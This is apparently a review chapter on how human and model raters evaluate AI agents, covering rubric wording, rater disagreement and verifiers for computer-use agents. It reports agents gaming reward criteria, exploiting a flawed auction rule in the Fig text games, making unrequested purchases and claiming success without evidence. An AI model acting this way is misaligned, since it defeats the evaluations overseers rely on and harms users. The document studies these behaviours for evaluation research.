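*The agent defends itself well.*

An observable version could be:

*Consider only enemy shots that reach the ship's row before the clip ends. Does the ship avoid every shot that was heading straight for it? If no shot was heading for it, answer "not applicable".*

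The table shows how raters might apply the two versions to five invented clips.

| What the clip shows | Vague criterion | Observable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The ship avoids two shots | Yes | Yes |
| A shot hits the ship | Probably no | No |
| The ship avoids one shot by moving into the path of another, which has not arrived when the clip ends | Raters disagree | Yes |
| The ship stays where the enemies cannot aim at it | Yes, from raters who know the game | Not applicable |
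| The ship repeatedly lines up with enemies and escapes at the last moment | Raters disagree | Yes |

With the observable version, raters can pause the clip and check their answer, and newcomers should agree with experienced players. The designer can also check whether a surprising label was a mistake. But the rewritten criterion, like the 2017 instructions, leaves out foresight. Raters who follow it will approve the ship that has just steered into danger and give no credit for staying out of danger altogether.

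An agent can exploit the difference. If each "yes" earns a reward and "not applicable" earns nothing, the agent does best by attracting shots so that it can dodge them. If "not applicable" counts as a pass, the agent can pass by hiding in a corner. The vague criterion gives raters more room to notice both tricks, as long as they understand the game and care about the tricks.

A second criterion can restore part of what the rewrite lost: *When the clip ends, does the ship still have time to avoid every shot on the screen?* This criterion concerns the quality of the agent's decisions, but raters can answer most of it from the final frame. It would help them identify a ship that moved into another shot's path, but not a poor long-term strategy, which no short clip can show.

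Raters can therefore use observable criteria to judge an agent's decisions as well as its outcomes. The model raters in *LH-Bench*, for example, checked the order in which an agent created its files, which is evidence about its decisions. Without such a record, raters have to rely on interpretation to judge decisions, however carefully the criterion is worded.

### Disagreement as error or information

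Researchers disagree about what low agreement means. Röttger and colleagues describe two legitimate approaches to collecting ratings. Under a prescriptive approach, raters apply one standard, so disagreement shows that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. Under a descriptive approach, raters report their own views, and disagreement is part of what the researchers want to find out. Kern and colleagues make a similar distinction. If a correct label exists, the effect of a screen layout is noise, but if different layouts produce equally valid labels, the choice of layout changes what the model learns.

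Treating disagreement as error is most justified when raters are judging an event. If two people disagree about whether a robot broke a cup, one of them is wrong. The same applies when a company has to enforce a specific policy. A social media firm needs labels that follow its rules, whatever raters think of those rules.

Disagreement between raters is most worth treating as information when people want different things. Röttger and colleagues cite an eight-country study by Jiang and colleagues, in which people differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country they considered support for mass murder very harmful. A majority vote would hide that difference by discarding the minority's view. Röttger and colleagues also cite Davani and colleagues, who found that modelling each rater separately predicted even the combined label better than training on one label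 per item.

Treating disagreement as information is expensive, because representing a population's views fairly may require dozens or hundreds of raters for every item. One study that Röttger and colleagues mention collected labels from 641 people but for only 15 examples. Treating disagreement this way also makes mistakes harder to find, because an unusual answer could be either an honest opinion or a slip.

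Suppose 12 of 20 people prefer a slow, quiet cleaning robot and 8 prefer a fast, noisy one. If the reward model learns from all 20 answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the quiet robot a reward about 0.41 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 12/8. If it learns only from the majority label, the preference looks unanimous. In either case, an agent that maximises reward will clean quietly every time if nothing else affects its reward. Recording the disagreement helps only if later training uses it, for example by learning separate reward models for people with different tastes.

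The 12–8 split could have several causes, which a single round of ratings cannot distinguish. Everyone might be unsure and lean slightly towards quiet, or there might be two groups with firm and opposite views. Asking the same people again would help to tell these apart. If each person picks quiet with a probability of 60% each time, 52% of them would repeat their first answer (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if they have firm views, nearly all of them would. Some people might also not have heard the noise, in which case a clip with better sound would bring them into agreement.

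Raters' reasons could also help, but *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters do not usually record which guideline they relied on. It proposes storing the guidelines with each item's label. Raters judging a clip of an agent could select the criterion that decided their answer. If two people chose different criteria, the rubric probably needs an order of priority. If they chose the same one but described different events, they need better evidence or a clearer definition. If they agreed on both and still gave different labels, more detailed wording could force their labels to match, but it would favor one person's values over the other's.

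## Raters at work in virtual worlds, robotics and computer tasks

Developers who rely on ratings rarely test two wordings side by side. Their records still show what raters can and cannot judge when an agent works for minutes at a time and may finish with a result that only looks right. People rated the agents in the virtual-world studies and most of the robot studies below. For computer tasks, language models now do much of the rating, and people check a sample.

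### Marks of progress in a simulated house

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used 5.1 million marks of progress or regress that people placed in about 365,000 recorded sessions. Raters watched each session from the agent's viewpoint, alongside the dialogue. When someone asked the agent to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll earned a positive mark and dropping it on the floor earned a negative one. These raters knew what the person had asked for and what the agent had already done, while the Atari raters had to ignore everything before the clip.

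The training software turns marks into a reward by comparing pairs of moments from the same session. Suppose the agent picks up the roll at 10 seconds and drops it at 20, and the rater marks the pickup as positive and the drop as negative. Second 15 should have a higher value than second 5, because only a positive mark lies between them. It should also have a higher value than second 25, because only a negative mark lies between those two. The software skips the pair of seconds 5 and 25 because both kinds of mark lie between them.

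Because each reward is a change in learned value, the rewards over a session add up to the last moment's value minus the first moment's. An agent that keeps picking up the roll and dropping it earns no net reward, provided the model gives the room the same value each time. This only partly protects against the fruitless loops that Ibarz and colleagues saw in Atari, because the value also depends on what happened earlier in the session.

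The team also trained the reward model on deliberately mismatched examples. For about a third of the sessions, they swapped in an instruction or a spoken answer from another session and treated the result as a failure. A reward model trained this way has to score behaviour by whether it matches the request instead of rewarding any tidy movement of objects.

The team compared the resulting agent with one that had only imitated people. In a scripted test of placing one object next to another, the new agent succeeded about twice as often. In live sessions, it succeeded 89% of the time, which was about 93% of the rate human players achieved in the same role. The gains were larger for moving and handling objects than for answering questions. For a tower-building task, the team collected new sessions and marks twice, and after the second round raters judged the agent successful more often than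 they did human players.

These results show that marks on whole sessions can train a capable agent. They provide little evidence about reliability, because most sessions had only one rater. The team also did not compare its marking instructions with any others.

### Minecraft tasks without a score

The BASALT contests asked research teams to build agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape and build with blocks. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen two farm animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the village's style without damaging the village. Each task had only a short description in English. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published the 2022 contest's judging records in *BEDD*.

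The judges were 65 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a short quiz about Minecraft. They watched videos of two players side by side and decided "which of the players is more successful at completing the task". They then explained their choice in writing and answered narrower questions. Some were about concrete achievements, such as whether a player had found a cave. Others were comparisons, such as which player seemed more human-like, with "draw" and "not applicable" as options. The 3,049 comparisons took 273 hours and produced 27,905 answers.

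Milani and colleagues ranked the players by applying TrueSkill to the overall verdicts. TrueSkill is similar to chess ratings but also estimates how uncertain each score is. Two expert human players scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best agent scored 0.73, and an agent that acted at random scored −1.35.

The answers to the narrower questions explain much that the ranking leaves out. The best agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but judges rated it much lower for the location and the photograph. In the cave task it seldom found a cave, yet it searched sensible places, which suggests that it had trouble recognising caves. A yes-or-no question about the result would have hidden both facts. The question about harm to the village would be misleading on its own, however. Milani and colleagues expect a random agent to do badly on everything except avoiding such harm, presumably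 because an agent that achieves nothing also destroys little.

A program sorted the judges' written reasons by tone:

| Task | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| Make a waterfall | 76% | 7% | 17% |
| Pen two animals | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| Build a house | 63% | 9% | 28% |

Milani and colleagues suggest that in the two easier tasks, judges focused on successes. In the harder ones, many judges may have been choosing the player who failed less badly, and a comparison records that choice the same way as a clear success. Tone is a crude summary, though, because it does not show which fault or achievement led to the verdict.

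The ranking also cannot separate disagreement between judges from differences between videos. Each agent played in several worlds, so two judges may have ranked the same agents differently because they saw different attempts. Measuring agreement between judges would require several verdicts on the same pair of videos.

Some rules concern how a player reaches the goal. Milani and colleagues told the people who recorded example games not to dig down from the surface to find a cave, and counted taking animals from existing pens as harm to the village. A player who dug into a cave and one who walked in can end up with the same view, so a judge needs the whole video to apply the digging rule.

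### Standing, walking and running

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested whether synthetic raters can stand in for people, using a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips per task, giving about 300,000 answers. The researchers labelled each pair with the majority answer and dropped the pair if that answer was "cannot tell". Raters read Christiano and colleagues' 2017 instructions for walking, and similar ones that Metcalf and colleagues wrote for standing and running.

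The table shows each agent's average score as a share of the score earned at the same point by an agent trained on the true reward. Feedback ended at step 190,000, and training continued to step 500,000.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round of feedback | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
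| | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first round, people and the program labelled the same clips of almost random movement, and agents trained on the human labels then scored higher in all three tasks. The largest difference was in walking, where they scored 0.87, against 0.69 for agents trained on the program's labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people guide a clumsy robot well but struggle once its behaviour comes close to the goal. In the standing task, for instance, the program can still tell apart two upright robots that look the same to a person.

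The instructions may have contributed too. The robot that people trained to walk learned to run instead, with both feet leaving the ground. The 2017 sheet puts movement to the right first and sets no upper limit on speed, so raters who followed it would have preferred a run. A rule that one foot must stay on the ground would have distinguished walking from running, but the study did not test one.

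Human labels matched the program's labels most often for walking and least often for standing, but training results could be similar without a close match. Training only on pairs where raters strongly agreed did not help much, probably in part because everyone agrees on the obvious pairs, which the reward model already predicts correctly. Developers who discard contested pairs to raise their agreement figures may therefore lose some of their most informative labels.

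### Ratings without a fixed scale

Raters who score one clip at a time normally have to fit their opinion to somebody else's scale. The learning method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* lets them add a level when they want a finer distinction and merge levels when they don't. The software takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by the total reward that the model predicts, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

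$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\text{rank}_i - \text{rating}_i)^2$$

If a person rated three clips 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The loss is zero when the order is right. Because only the order matters, nobody has to specify how much better "good" is than "okay". An older method needed a numerical boundary between levels and pulled all clips with the same rating towards the same total, even if some were clearly better than others.

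The researchers tested both methods with human ratings on two robot tasks. Agents trained with the new method did better, although results varied considerably between participants. Participants reported that rating took little mental effort.

A flexible scale removes disagreement over how to use the numbers, but raters can still disagree about what counts as good. A rater who cares about distance and one who cares about a steady landing will still rank the clips differently. The method can merge the lowest levels over time, but this only partly solves the problem of standards that shift as an agent improves. The study's proofs assume that each level covers a separate range of the person's true totals, without errors. A shifting standard breaks that assumption unless someone rates the early clips again.

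### What a final screen leaves out

Computer-use agents click, type and scroll as a person would. A rater who only compares an agent's final screen with the user's request can miss unwanted actions. For example, an agent asked to buy one lamp may end on a page confirming that order after buying two other lamps. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) gives a similar example of unwanted purchases and treats them as a side effect, whether or not the agent completed the task. Six experts labelled its recordings of agents by answering separate questions about success, side effects and repetitive loops.

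Other evidence never appears on the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) points out that many conditions for success lie in an application's internal state, and it supplies a program for each application to read that state directly. Such programs can verify a hidden result but may still miss how the agent reached it. *Anchor* (2026), which tests agents in business software, checks only the final records, so the same checks work whether an agent writes code or clicks. But an agent that read confidential salary files while producing the right invoice could pass, because reading a file leaves the records unchanged.

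*CUARewardBench* (2025) had people mark bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. An action counts as incorrect if it makes the required final state less likely, so that the agent needs extra steps to repair the damage. This definition resembles the change in expected return, with the chance of success in place of reward, and has the same weakness when luck is involved. If an agent has to book the cheapest flight and clicks the first result without sorting the list, the click counts as correct if that flight happens to be the cheapest, because it brought the agent closer to success. To mark the click down, a rater must consider what the agent had reason to expect when it clicked.

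An agent may do everything right and still fail because a website demands a password that the user never supplied. One solution is to leave such runs out. *OSReward* (2026) discards recordings spoiled by network failures, frozen programs or persistent blocks against automated visitors, so that a "fail" reflects the agent's own performance. People then labelled the remaining runs in roughly 800 hours of work. Discarding the spoiled runs makes the test of ability fair, but it also removes the cases that show what an agent does when it gets stuck, such as whether it reports the obstacle or invents an order number.

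### Separate scores for result and conduct

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, keep the blocked runs and give every run two scores. Both come from a model rater. The score for the result is a yes or no to the question of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The score for conduct, which the researchers call the process score, is the share of available points the agent earned under a rubric:

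$$\text{conduct} = \frac{\text{points earned on applicable criteria}}{\text{points available on applicable criteria}}$$

A hypothetical rubric for ordering blue running shoes might give 4 points for finding the right model, 3 for choosing the colour and size, and 3 for adding the shoes to the basket. If the shop requires a password before adding items to the basket, a careful agent still scores 10 out of 10 for conduct, even though the result is a failure. An agent that chose the wrong colour before reaching the same page would score 7.

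The rubric depends on a distinction between faults and obstacles. Rosset and colleagues give these examples, among others:

| Outside the agent's control, no deduction | Within the agent's control, deduction |
|---|---|
| A login page without a supplied password | Choosing the wrong product or place |
| A product that is sold out or discontinued | Claiming success without evidence |
| No search result that meets every condition | Giving up after one failed attempt |

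Other rules keep the scoring fair. The model writes the rubric from the task alone, because a model that writes the rubric while scoring tends to invent criteria to suit what the agent did. It leaves out requirements the user never stated, and the agent should not lose points again under later criteria for an early mistake. Some criteria are conditional. If the user wants ordinary blueberries only when organic ones are unavailable, the criterion for ordinary ones does not apply when the shop has organic ones.

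Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so the model rater searches for them separately. An unrequested warranty nearly always makes the result a failure but removes only part of the conduct score.

Rosset and colleagues applied both scores to agents on three sets of web tasks. One agent used the small model Fara-7B and the other GPT-5. The table compares the share of runs that passed under these scores with the share that passed under each set's own model rater.

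| Test and agent | Test's own rater | Conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web, Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench, Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench, GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% |

Raters passed the agents' conduct 8 to 24 percentage points more often than the result. If developers rewarded only results, an agent that acted well but failed would get the same feedback as one that made mistakes from the start. In some cases, the choice of rater made an even larger difference. On WebVoyager, the test's own rater judged Fara-7B successful in three-quarters of its runs, while the new rater judged it successful in well under half.

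### How well people agree about conduct

To check the model rater, Rosset and colleagues hired outside raters to judge 106 runs from Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people per run. After practising on ten runs with known answers, the raters saw the task, the rubric without its scores and the recording for each run. Agreement between people, measured by kappa, was 0.53 to 0.57 for the result and 0.36 to 0.45 for conduct. People find it harder to agree on conduct even with a shared rubric, probably because they have to weigh many steps and decide which problems the agent could have avoided.

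The model rater's agreement with the human labels was about as good, at 0.58 for the result and 0.43 for conduct. The model and the human raters used the same rubric, which may have raised their agreement. The model was also strict, failing 31% of the runs that people had passed and passing only 8% of those they had failed. This strictness is useful for a cautious evaluation, but a developer who used the model to select training examples would lose many good ones.

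People gave their own ratings before seeing the model's verdict and reasoning. They then changed 16.6% of their judgements about results, nearly always from success to failure, after reading about something they had missed. Faults are evidently easy to overlook in long recordings. Some people may also have deferred to a confident explanation. The study can't rule this out because it did not test how often people would accept false claims of a fault.

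Rating guidelines can affect judgments as much as raters' attention does. According to Rosset and colleagues, the expert raters for *AgentRewardBench* agreed with one another 89.3% of the time. But when Rosset and colleagues applied their own guidelines to 30 runs that those experts had called successful, they judged 8 of them failures.

### What developers do with the two scores

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from a company in Shanghai, builds on this approach to choose recordings for training computer-use agents. Its model rater reports on the result separately from the quality of the steps, efficiency, side effects, the cause of any failure and its own uncertainty.

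The rater can also examine the computer after the agent has finished. If the task was to export a spreadsheet as a PDF, the recording may show that the agent pressed "export". The rater can check the folder to confirm that a file exists, but must open it to see whether the contents are right. *VeriCUA* (2026) also argues that model raters must gather such evidence themselves, because recordings miss part of the computer's state. A rater could change that state while inspecting it, so NorthCUA's rater first saves evidence of the final state and logs its own actions separately.

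Separate scores let developers choose different examples for different purposes. They can require high efficiency for a set of concise demonstrations, and keep successful runs in which the agent took a wrong turn and corrected it for a set that teaches recovery. With one combined score, the wrong turn would count the same in both sets.

In NorthCUA, conduct influences which recordings the agent imitates, but the later reinforcement learning stage rewards only outcomes, which programs check. If those programs miss a careless or intrusive step, this stage does not discourage it. A separate conduct score affects what an agent learns only to the extent that developers use it in training.

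### Attempt, execution and success

In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) placed language models in text games designed to tempt them into behaviours such as deception, betrayal and sabotage. A model rater, helped by programs that checked each game's records, judged separately whether the player tried the behaviour, carried it out and achieved the intended effect.

In one auction, the player had 100 coins to bid on three items. The ordinary version rejected bids that added up to more than 100. An altered version checked each bid separately, so a player could bid 70 coins twice. In the altered version, the models tried to exploit the rules in 13 of 15 games and succeeded in all 13. In the ordinary version, they tried in 2 of 15 games and failed both times. A rater who looked only at results would have missed those two attempts.

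The instructions also set a high standard of evidence. The rater must not treat a submitted move as proof that the game accepted it, or treat a rise in score or the player's own account as proof that the behaviour took place. It also must not assume that a player knew something visible only in the game's internal records. If the evidence doesn't establish an answer, the rater must leave the answer blank and name the missing evidence.

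Blank answers still affect the final figures, as the theory of hidden events predicts. Of 3,060 games, 373 had no usable answer about attempts, including some that broke off or ended in a refusal. Gu and colleagues left these out and reported an average attempt rate of 45.2%. They also published what the rate would be if every missing answer were "no" (40.6%) or "yes" (53.8%), which lets readers see how much it depends on the missing answers.

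One rubric defined successful cooperation as producing a "mutually beneficial outcome", and the model rater sometimes treated this as winning the game. In Avalon, a game of hidden roles, it identified 15 cases of cooperation but rated only two as successful, mostly because another player later eliminated the one who had cooperated. Limiting the criterion to the joint action's immediate effect would have kept these later events out of the rating.

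People checked the ratings of attempts in 57 games. Ratings made with a general rubric for each behaviour matched the human label in 49 games, while those made with rubrics written for the individual game matched in 44. But the game-specific rubrics gave no answer in eight games, compared with one for the general rubric. In the 49 games where both gave an answer, the game-specific rubrics matched the human label 44 times and the general rubric 43 times. The general rubric's apparent advantage therefore came from counting missing answers as errors.

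Two people independently rated 20 of these games for attempts and agreed on 17. Reviewers agreed much less when Gu and colleagues asked whether the other players in a game behaved realistically. In two batches of games, they gave the same yes-or-no answer 57% and 72% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.11 and −0.13.
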